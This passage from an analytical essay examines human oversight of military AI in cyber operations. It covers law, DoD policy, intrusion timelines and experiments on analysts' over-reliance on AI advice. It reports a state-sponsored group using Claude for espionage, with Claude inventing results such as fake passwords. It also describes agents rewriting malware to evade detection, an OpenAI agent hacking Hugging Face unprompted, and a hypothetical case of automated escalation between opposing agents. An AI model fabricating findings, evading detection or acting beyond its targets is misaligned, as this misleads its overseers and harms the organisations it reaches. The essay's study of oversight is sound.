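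Suppose one of the eight soldiers handles the AI that produced the 30% estimate. She remembers from its training that it overreacts to logins at night, because the practice networks had no night shift. Within seconds, she suspects that the true figure is lower. Wood values such "gut feelings" as a fast check when there is no time to go through the data.

However, gut feelings improve with feedback. A dog's handler sees it bite the wrong person, but an AI's handler may never learn of an intrusion it missed, and so would develop a good sense of the system's precision but a poor sense of its recall. Wood's demand that handlers try to break the system partly addresses this, because they could plant intrusions and count how many it missed, but this would only test it against methods they had thought of.

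Wood adds that a fault in one AI system can spread through a network to many others, unlike a dog's bad habit. Soldiers may also become too attached to machines, and Wood repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Explanations from the AI could help a handler predict its behavior but could also give her a false sense of security, and Wood accepts that only research on real teams can settle which effect is larger.

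The dog-handler model also fits badly with AI at an operational headquarters. A handler at headquarters would know the system but not the port, while a handler in the unit would see only the system's short messages. If a supplier replaces the underlying AI model, the handler has to work with a system that looks the same but may behave differently. Armed forces could keep each version in service for longer or repeat the handler's training after each change, but both would be expensive while AI is improving this quickly.

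### Checking work faster than a person can read

All of these theories assume that a person can contribute something in the time available. Suppose an agent searches the port's logs in two minutes and writes a 5,000-word case for isolating the server. A soldier who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes just to read it, before checking any of the logs herself. If the intruder needs only 10 minutes to ruin the pump software, she has to approve the isolation without reading the full case, or her approval will come too late.

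Often, though, checking an answer takes far less time than finding it. The soldier could skip the 5,000 words and test the most important claim in about a minute by calling the foreman to ask whether the technician was at work. Neither the call nor reading the whole document would reveal what the agent had left out.

People can also make some decisions beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) criticize the popular idea of "meaningful human control" because it assumes that people will micromanage machines with little autonomy. They propose that the machine work from the commander's intent, within stated limits and an accepted level of risk, as a human subordinate does. However, a machine may not know that it should not cut off the fuel on the day the ships arrive, which a human subordinate would know without being told. Hepworth and colleagues judge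 that several principles of this style of command apply only partly to machines.

For the port, a short list of servers might be enough. The agent could isolate any server not on the list but would have to ask before isolating a listed one, such as the pump server. Isolation suits this arrangement because the staff can reconnect a wrongly isolated server within minutes, whereas they cannot undo the erasure of its only copy of the data. Keeping the list up to date would again require someone who understands both the network and the mission. For the listed servers, the commander would still have to accept either some delay or some unchecked decisions.

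### What the law of armed conflict requires of people

Unlike these theories, which designers may ignore, the law of armed conflict binds commanders. Many of its rules on attacks appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified this treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at military targets. The rules on precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify a target and to limit harm to civilians. They must also not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take these precautions, though it does not require a person to approve every step a machine takes.

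Isolating the pump server is not an attack, because the soldiers would be disconnecting a machine on their own side's network, but knocking out the relay server abroad might be. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy explain that the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence. Lawyers usually take this to mean acts that can be expected to injure people or damage objects. They disagree about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it counts, and whether data are an object.

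Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allied states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and exploits targets by itself, disables military systems and causes severe knock-on effects for civilians. One state considers the operation an attack and applies all the rules on attacks. The other considers it an ordinary military operation, so it accepts a general duty of constant care for civilians but not the specific duties to verify targets and weigh the harm. States therefore have an incentive to design operations that stay just below the threshold of an attack. Most offensive cyber operations probably take place outside armed conflict, where other law applies, including human rights law.

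If the strike on the relay server counts as an attack, verifying the target is difficult even without AI. The hosting company may also serve hospitals or shops, and the third country's neutrality raises further questions. Processing the data at headquarters makes verification harder, because the soldiers who would strike have only a short message to go on. To meet the duty to verify, a commander would be wise to have the analyst, who has the logs, check the target before anyone permits the unit to strike.

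Pouw and Pijpers observe that people generally stay involved in planning, but that their oversight weakens when forces select targets and carry out and monitor the operation. AI that acts at high speed across many networks can remove that oversight almost entirely. Malware that picks its own targets after release is the hardest case, because planners cannot verify a target that the software has not yet chosen. They could limit the software to networks they had already checked, but it would lose some of the adaptability that made it attractive. There is a similar problem with legal reviews of new weapons, because a system that keeps adapting may behave differently after the review.

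Pouw and Pijpers doubt that AI in cyber operations is a uniquely difficult legal problem. They attribute much of the difficulty to vague terms in the law, the nature of cyberspace, or features of AI that also affect drones. That seems right about the rules, but in practice a drone's operator can often see a building and the people near it, while someone attacking a rented server usually has nothing comparable to look at.

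### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the think tank CSIS published before the revision, pointed out that department policy neither used the phrase "human in the loop" nor banned autonomous weapons. Anyone who wanted to develop one had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

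The Department of Defense's 2023 directive entirely excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Michael Horowitz, who then oversaw the policy, said that the department had also left them out in 2012 and saw no need to add them because other policies covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Those policies include the largely classified rules on who may approve an operation, so outsiders cannot tell how much human judgment they require. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the exclusion in March.

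On June 5, 2026, the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the exclusion still stands on the public record. The summary of the order by Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions respect for the chain of command as an aim of the reviews, but no change to the treatment of cyber.

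The debate over the revision has mostly concerned physical weapons. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a hurried update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS would go further and treat the kill chain itself, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive could then cover headquarters AI that selects missile targets, but AI that selects servers for a cyber unit to target would still fall outside it unless the department also dropped the exclusion.

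Congress may write some of this into law. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that emphasize human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The committee also urged the department to make the most of these technologies. Written rules may not be enough, though. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by Congress's auditors, who found that the department's AI projects did not always closely follow its existing guidelines.

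## How fast cyber operations move: theory and cases

The main argument for military AI is that cyber operations leave too little time for human judgment. In its budget documents for fiscal year 2027, US Cyber Command wrote that it must respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve" (Matishak, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, 2026). The command requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations, up from $5 million the year before.

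Some parts of an operation are much faster than others. An attacker first prepares by studying the target and building tools, then gains access by getting into the network and reaching the right machines, and finally executes the operation by stealing data or doing damage. The defender has to detect the attack and respond to it. The intruder at the port, for example, may have spent a month learning which server controlled the pumps, then copied his file in a second at 2:14.

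### The attack on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, dates the first signs of an intruder at the heat plant to March 2025, about nine months earlier. Over the next few months, the intruder explored the industrial control systems and, in July, copied the database of user accounts. The intruder spread this activity out and worked mostly during business hours. Similar activity appeared late in the year, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that it came from the same attacker, so preparing the attack may have taken less than nine months.

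The destruction took less than a day and seems to have been partly automated. At the wind and solar farms, the attack went through devices in order of their network addresses. If it failed on one, it skipped the rest of that part of the network, whereas a person would probably have tried the next device.

The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked the program meant to erase the data. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also shut down a steam turbine at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. Its operators reacted promptly and the heat stayed on, but the investigation into how the attackers got in took more than three months.

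Speed mattered at the very end, when the software stopped the data-wiping program faster than any person could have. Before that, the defenders at the large plant had plenty of time, because the same software had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords several months before the sabotage. An AI could have taken a week to pick this warning out of the noise and pass it to an analyst, and it would still have helped. In this case, AI at a headquarters would have been useful mainly for the amount it can read, and much less for its speed.

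### Intrusions run by AI agents

Attackers who use AI agents can work much faster. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

People's share of the important decisions was much larger. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Adding two minutes to one hour, or ten minutes to four hours, lengthens the work by only 3 or 4%. The attackers would have saved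 little time by dropping the approval, unless the AI often had to wait for someone to come to the keyboard. They also benefited from the review because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

Attackers have since delegated more to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases up to August 2026, in which people generally still set the targets and reviewed what the AI stole. Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack when it published an earlier report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. In November 2026, it described what its analysts believe is the first such attack, as Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment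 and education websites.

Later that month, Switzerland confirmed the first five cyberattacks on Swiss targets that used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure operators, but none caused major disruption.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware attack in which AI agents did work that would take human teams about two weeks in under ten hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the agents were about eight times as fast. ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) summarizes a case in which one person did several weeks' work in three days.

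These are some of the times that investigators have documented:

| Stage | What happened | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | From the first intrusion at the large Polish heat plant to the sabotage | About 9 months, if one group did both | CERT Polska |
| Access | AI found and exploited a weakness | 1 to 4 hours, plus 2 to 10 minutes of human review | Anthropic |
| Access | Criminals using AI went from one stolen credential to full control of a cloud system | About 3 hours | Anthropic |
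| Execution | AI copied and sorted a database | 2 to 6 hours, plus 5 to 20 minutes of human review | Anthropic |
| Detection | From the first suspicious activity at the large heat plant to the blocked attack | About 9 months | CERT Polska |
| Response | Anthropic traced the espionage campaign and closed the accounts | 10 days | Anthropic |

The table probably overstates how uniformly fast AI-run intrusions are. Investigators can only time the attacks they discover, and a patient intruder who uses AI quietly may go undetected. Unit 42 and Anthropic also sell products for defending against these attacks, and the human times in the comparisons are estimates. Still, several unrelated investigators have found that AI cuts weeks of work to days or hours, so the speedup is very likely real.

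### Cyber persistence theory and the subversive trilemma

Bass and Shives base part of their case for faster units on cyber persistence theory, which Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed. The theory starts from the fact that networks connect every state to every other. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that this keeps opponents in constant contact, whereas contact is intermittent in other kinds of conflict. The technology also keeps changing and always contains weaknesses.

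A defender who stops an attack today may therefore be no safer tomorrow. Slides on the theory, published by the research firm NSI (2023), state that "you defend only in the moment". If the soldiers at the port throw the intruder out on Tuesday, he still has his tools and skills, and can return on Wednesday with another password. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, concluded that a state needs better defenses but must also keep the initiative, by continually finding weaknesses before its opponents do and making them react.

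The theory supports working continuously more than deciding in seconds. A team that hunts for intruders every day for a year keeps the initiative even if it spends an afternoon on each decision. Speed still matters in the longer race to find weaknesses, because a team that needs a month to find what its opponent finds in a day will always be reacting.

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why operations often take so long. Hackers get results by secretly exploiting the victim's own systems. Once the victim notices, he can delete the malicious software and repair the flaw, so discovery usually means failure. Staying hidden takes effort, which limits three things:

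- Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity is how badly it hurts each target and how many targets it reaches.
- Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and over the effects.

An attacker who improves one of these usually does worse on the others, and can maximize two at most. An intruder who rushes at the port may disable the payroll server by mistake. If he attacks all thirty sites at once, thirty groups of defenders have a chance to notice him. He might need months of study to stop the pumps at the hour the ships arrive without affecting the civilian fuel depot next door.

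Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that it held. A single conflict is limited evidence. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors in concluding that cyber operations are of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that the more important and urgent the goal is, the less well operations tend to work. If that is right, eight soldiers have a poor chance of disabling an opponent's system before the ships arrive in three days.

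Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan add in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that a state may have no suitable tool ready when it wants to retaliate, and that if it does have one, it may lose the tool by using it.

### Whether AI loosens these limits

The best argument that AI speeds up cyber operations is that it reduces the human labor involved. Maschmeyer attributes much of the delay in these operations to learning how an unfamiliar system works and writing code to exploit it, which can take months. AI can now do a lot of this work. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators who had AI examine network devices around the clock, which produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. AI agents can also work on many targets at once, so an attacker can reach more of them without spending longer on each.

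AI may also make lost tools easier to replace. Anthropic describes a Russian-linked espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing ways to recognize their tools, but doing so may now delay an attacker very little.

Rebuilding malware, however, only changes how it looks to defenders. If the port repairs the flaw or changes the stolen password, the intruder has to find another way in. According to Otto, Google's investigators found that the automated tools were faster but less stealthy and left noisy traces, the kind of trade-off Maschmeyer predicts. But Italy's incident response team reported that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic by itself, so defenders may notice the agent only if they look at the pattern of its actions.

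Most of these attackers could also choose easy victims. The Hacker News reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as missing login checks. Amazon studied a novice who used AI to compromise security devices in dozens of countries. The attacker struggled to adapt when plans met resistance, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*. A military unit that needs a particular server on a particular night cannot switch to an easier target, as a criminal who will accept any victim can.

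Secrecy also limits how much AI can speed up an operation. Suppose an intruder needs eight weeks to study the port's systems and two more to move through the network slowly enough to pass for a technician. If AI cuts the study to two days, the operation falls from 70 days to 16. An intruder who shortens the other 14 days by moving faster is more likely to be caught. AI has probably made every combination of speed, intensity and control easier to achieve, but attackers still have to trade one against another.

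### Which decisions leave no time for people

The decisions that people are too slow to make are mostly defensive. No analyst could have stopped the data-erasing program at the Polish heat plant in time. Italy's team has seen agents adapt within seconds, so an analyst who had to approve each block could not keep up. OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes attackers who gained full control of a cloud system in under 10 minutes, which might be less time than it takes to wake someone and explain the problem.

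For such cases, people have to decide in advance. *Cyber C2* (2024), a paper on commanding cyber operations, proposes writing down a commander's intent and the limits of authority in a form that machines can interpret. A simple example is the list of port servers that an agent may not isolate without asking. Some advance decisions need no AI. In Unit 42's case, the agents tried to plant back doors in the victim's code, but a standing control on code changes stopped them.

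Whether people can stop a three-hour takeover depends on how soon they see the alert. Suppose an alert reaches headquarters in 5 minutes, an analyst studies it for 25 and the soldiers take another 10 to approve isolating the server. They finish in 40 minutes, with more than two hours left. But if the alert waits in a queue until morning, they are too late. A better filter or a night shift would fix that delay while still requiring the soldiers' approval.

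Offensive decisions more often feel urgent when they aren't. The attacker usually chooses when to act, and the Chinese group's approvals took minutes in operations that lasted hours. Even the strike on the relay server can probably wait. The soldiers can cut its connection to the port in seconds by blocking its address there, and someone can then spend a day finding out who else uses the server. Some offensive decisions are urgent, such as jamming a drone already overhead, but few of these involve a long intrusion into a foreign network.

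Decisions about a whole campaign are slower still. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that they take time because the people with a stake in them want different things and have not always said what they want. Faster machines would not remove the need to find out. At the port, an AI could compare ten plans for protecting the fuel in a minute, but the division and the port's civilian owner might need all morning to agree on who goes without.

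The danger of acting quickly also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI and critical infrastructure, warns of a "speed-oversight gap" in which machines take irreversible steps before people can review them. This danger is much smaller when an agent isolates a server than when it erases one, because an isolated server can be reconnected.

### Haste, over-reliance and escalation

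Time pressure could make people rely too much on AI even if they know its faults. Suppose an analyst reviews 24 cases in an eight-hour shift, spending 20 minutes on each. If the opponent's agents quadruple the number of cases, she has five minutes for each. She may then open only two of the 40 events behind a case instead of the ten she used to open. If the AI is usually right, she will rarely regret skipping the others, so she will probably skip them on quiet days as well. Only controlled experiments can measure how strong this effect is.

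False urgency could do the same harm. A commander who has heard about ten-minute takeovers might set a ten-minute limit for every decision, including those that could wait a day. The staff would then approve reports without reading them, even when the operation allowed time to do so. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised a related worry about physical targets, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

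The danger grows if both sides automate. For example, an opponent's agent might probe the port's network to gather information. The port's agent could misclassify the probe as the start of sabotage and disable the relay server abroad. If the opponent also uses that server to send orders to its ships, its system could classify the outage as the start of a larger attack and cut the port's power. This could all happen within a few minutes, without anyone on either side deciding to escalate.

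None of the cases above involved two automated militaries, and there are good reasons to doubt that exchanges between them would lead to war. Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber operations usually do too little damage for a state to answer them with force, and Maschmeyer notes that the escalation many feared has not happened. But both arguments draw on a period when operations took a long time to prepare and people approved them. If AI lets a state find a way into an opponent's network at short notice, that state will more often have a means of retaliation ready.

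Fear may also lead states to automate faster than the results justify. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that a state might delegate decisions to AI mainly because it believes its rivals have done so. Agents can also act where nobody intended. According to Otto, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, in the summer of 2026, in an incident that did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. If a government's agent hacked a foreign ministry in the same way, that government might struggle to convince anyone that it was an accident.

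An agent ordered to retaliate on the day of an attack would also have to guess who was responsible. A month after the Polish attacks, investigators still disagreed. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026).

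## Controlled experiments on how analysts rely on AI

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong answer, and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. At the end of a long shift, an analyst who distrusts an AI system may still approve whatever it recommends. Researchers can measure the behavior by giving people an AI adviser, making it wrong on purpose in some cases and counting how often they follow it. If a randomly chosen group judges the same cases without the adviser, the difference in mistakes between the two groups shows how many came from the AI.

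### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft has built an AI agent to sort them. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, one at a time, as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. For each email, the analyst could open a folder with screenshots, the text, the links and cleaned attachments. Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

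- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, then the rest. They could read the agent's verdict and reasons for every email. They also knew that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.
- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

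The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono added errors for the analysts to catch. He relabeled some malicious emails as harmless, with a plausible reason, and some harmless ones as malicious. Every queue contained one error of each kind, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. The agent therefore had a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate, and a correct answer on a malicious email scored four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

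The real product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts read only the flagged ones. Bono estimated the effect by combining the aware group's answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. By this estimate, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared, and 17% came from its verdicts and reasons.

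Their F1 score was also 77% better, at 0.93 against 0.53. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both headline figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original 93 emails. Analysts who read only the emails flagged by a perfect agent cannot raise a false alarm, so their precision is automatically 100%. With the 80% agent, F1 rose by 48%, to 0.77, and recall did not change significantly. If, in addition, a fifth of the emails were malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many threats per minute. This gain is still large, and it is a better guide than the headline figures to what an imperfect agent can do.

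The planted errors had very different effects, depending on which way the agent was wrong:

| Type of email | What the analysts did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent flagged it | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent cleared it | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flagged it | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrongly cleared it | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

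Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared (about 26 of 56 people, with one such email each), while controls missed 17% (about 9 of 52). This difference is very unlikely to be chance. Following wrong advice is technically an error of commission, but the result was the same as with an error of omission because a real threat got through.

The aware group was not significantly worse on the agent's false alarms, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept its malicious verdicts without scrutiny. He also reports that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. The evidence on false alarms is weaker than it sounds, because the study had so few people that it could have missed a real increase in errors of as much as 25 percentage points, and because the controls, who had no AI to mislead them, called almost half of these harmless emails malicious.

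The aware analysts had good reason to believe the agent's "harmless" verdicts. They knew that 95% of these verdicts were right, and believing them prevented many false alarms. Under the trial's scoring, they would have earned about 18.5 points on the 20 cleared emails, compared with 15.7 for the controls. Relying on the agent was sensible if a missed threat was only four times as bad as a false alarm.

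### What happens to 1,000 reports

Suppose an organization receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are malicious, and its agent has a precision and recall of 80%. The agent flags 100 reports, 80 of them malicious. It clears the other 900, including 20 that are malicious. If analysts behave as they did in Microsoft's trial, three ways of dividing the work give these results:

| What analysts read | Reports read | Lost among the 20 wrongly cleared | Total threats found | False alarms |
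|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only flagged reports | 100 | 20 | 70 | 11 |
| Everything, with verdicts | 1,000 | 9 | 81 | 134 |
| Everything, unaided | 1,000 | 3 | 82 | 318 |

Analysts who read only the reports flagged by the AI confirm 88% of the 80 threats in them, or about 70, and miss the other 20. If they read every report with the AI's verdicts, they also catch 54% of those 20, for a total of about 81. Unaided analysts catch 83% of the 20 but only 82% of the 80, so their total is almost the same, at about 82.

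In this example, therefore, showing analysts the verdicts does not help them find more threats, but it prevents many false alarms. Among the 900 cleared reports, analysts who see the verdicts miss about six more threats and raise about 185 fewer false alarms, or roughly 32 fewer for each additional threat missed. The verdicts also change which threats get through. Unaided analysts miss 18 threats, only three of which the agent would also have missed. With verdicts, they miss 19, including nine that the agent missed. An attacker who learns what kind of email the agent clears can send more of it, and analysts who see the verdicts will be less likely to catch it than unaided analysts.

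Forwarding only the flagged reports looks worst in the table, but few teams can read every report. A team with time for 100 reports would find about 70 threats by reading flagged ones and only about eight by reading a random selection. Without the agent, it would need to read about 860 reports to find 70 threats. The agent is clearly worth having for an overloaded team, even though nobody sees the 20 threats it fails to flag.

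### From emails to intrusion data

Military intrusion data would change these numbers, mainly because threats are much rarer. If 200 of the port's 2 million overnight events belonged to an intruder, an agent that kept its 80% recall and the email example's false-positive rate (20 in 900) would flag 160 real events and about 44,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 250 flags would be real. Headquarters would have to use a stricter setting and accept more missed threats. Unaided review, the last row of the table, would not be feasible.

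On the other hand, an intruder usually leaves more than one trace. If he left five, and the filter had an independent 80% chance of catching each, it would miss all five only about once in 3,000 intrusions. But real traces are not independent, because an intruder who passes for a technician in one log probably does so in others. Even finding him is not enough if the filter drops another of his traces, such as the wrong passwords on the port's generator.

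The consequences of a mistake also vary much more, so one trade-off between misses and false alarms cannot suit both the pump server and the guest wireless network.

Bono's analysts also had a folder of evidence for every email. Soldiers with only a short message from headquarters might reject fewer of the AI's false alarms than the analysts did, unless they could check the alarms on site.

### Advice about friendly and hostile aircraft

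In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. Some participants heard that the adviser had gone through extensive testing, while others heard that testing was still under way.

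How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, meaning what they knew about it and how much they had used it. People with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

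The curve suggests that a short introduction to AI might make soldiers rely on it more, and that only further training would make them more careful. But Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways. Their statistical model also explained very little of the variation in who switched. Moreover, switching is the right choice when the advice is right. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more background used the AI's advice more accurately, which is some evidence that background improved judgment and did not just make people stubborn.

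Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier pictures, which participants could check for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for factors such as age and sex, the estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

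Cadets were no better than the other group at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. Under-reliance can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

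Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably explain the cadets' lower error rate, but their study cannot prove this. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and by then more people had used AI. They also identified 77% of practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, which is close to guessing, although practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model. The most encouraging result for training is that cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

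The two tasks were too different to compare the cadets' 8% directly with the 46% in Microsoft's trial, even though 8% looks far better. Everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, and people may not like to abandon an answer they have already given, whereas Microsoft's analysts saw the verdict together with the email. The aircraft was also always on the screen, so nobody had to notice something that the AI had failed to point out.

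Better AI may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Better AI can still improve the overall result. If the agent in the 1,000-report example had a recall of 98%, it would wrongly clear only two threats. Even if analysts who read every report alongside the agent's verdict missed both, they would miss fewer wrongly cleared threats than the nine they miss with the 80% agent. But they would add almost nothing as a check on the agent's remaining mistakes.

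### Early impressions, forecasts and shared mistakes

During a real shift, an analyst's judgment in each case may depend on how the AI did in earlier ones. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people sort a series of simulated security alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. People who saw the tool succeed early often began to accept its advice almost automatically, while those who saw it fail early tended to keep checking and overriding it, even after it improved. Confident wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, even when the alert itself was no clearer.

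If this is right, a unit whose AI makes a bad mistake on the first day may ignore the AI's correct warnings for weeks. But the evidence is thin. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants or any statistical tests, and some participants were not professional analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some people could have seen early errors. A proper test would randomize the order.

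An AI can also predict what an opponent will do and leave the choice to the person. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 online workers from software and IT jobs defend a simulated network against an AI attacker for 40 rounds. The network had six points, which held data of different value. Each round, the player chose one point to protect while the attacker chose one to attack. If the attacker chose a different point from the player, the data at the attacked point were lost. Half the players saw forecasts of the attacker's moves. They protected 85.9% of the data by value, against 85.3% for the other half, but the difference was not reliable.

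This was a weak test of forecasts. The attacker could take only one of six points in each round. If the points had been equally valuable, a player who guessed wrong every time would still have kept 83% of the data, and one who chose at random would have kept 86%, about what the players achieved. The workers also picked which version to play, and with 40 in each, the study was probably too small to detect a small benefit. Players with forecasts finished in about six minutes on average, compared with nearly eight for those without. Aref and colleagues note that the forecasts may have helped players focus, or that players may have followed the numbers without thinking.

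Aref and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together do not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, and that this is mainly true of decision tasks. Microsoft's results fit this pattern. An agent with 80% precision and recall has an F1 score of 0.80 alone, slightly higher than the 0.77 analysts reached when they reviewed its flags. In the example of 1,000 reports, their review removes nine of the agent's 20 false alarms but also discards ten of the 80 real threats it flagged. A team that cares more about catching threats than avoiding false alarms would do better to act on every flag.

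Skipping human review is reasonable for deleting emails, which someone can restore. It would be reckless for disabling a server abroad, where a commander has to answer for the result. But if review is meant to improve accuracy, armed forces should test whether it does.

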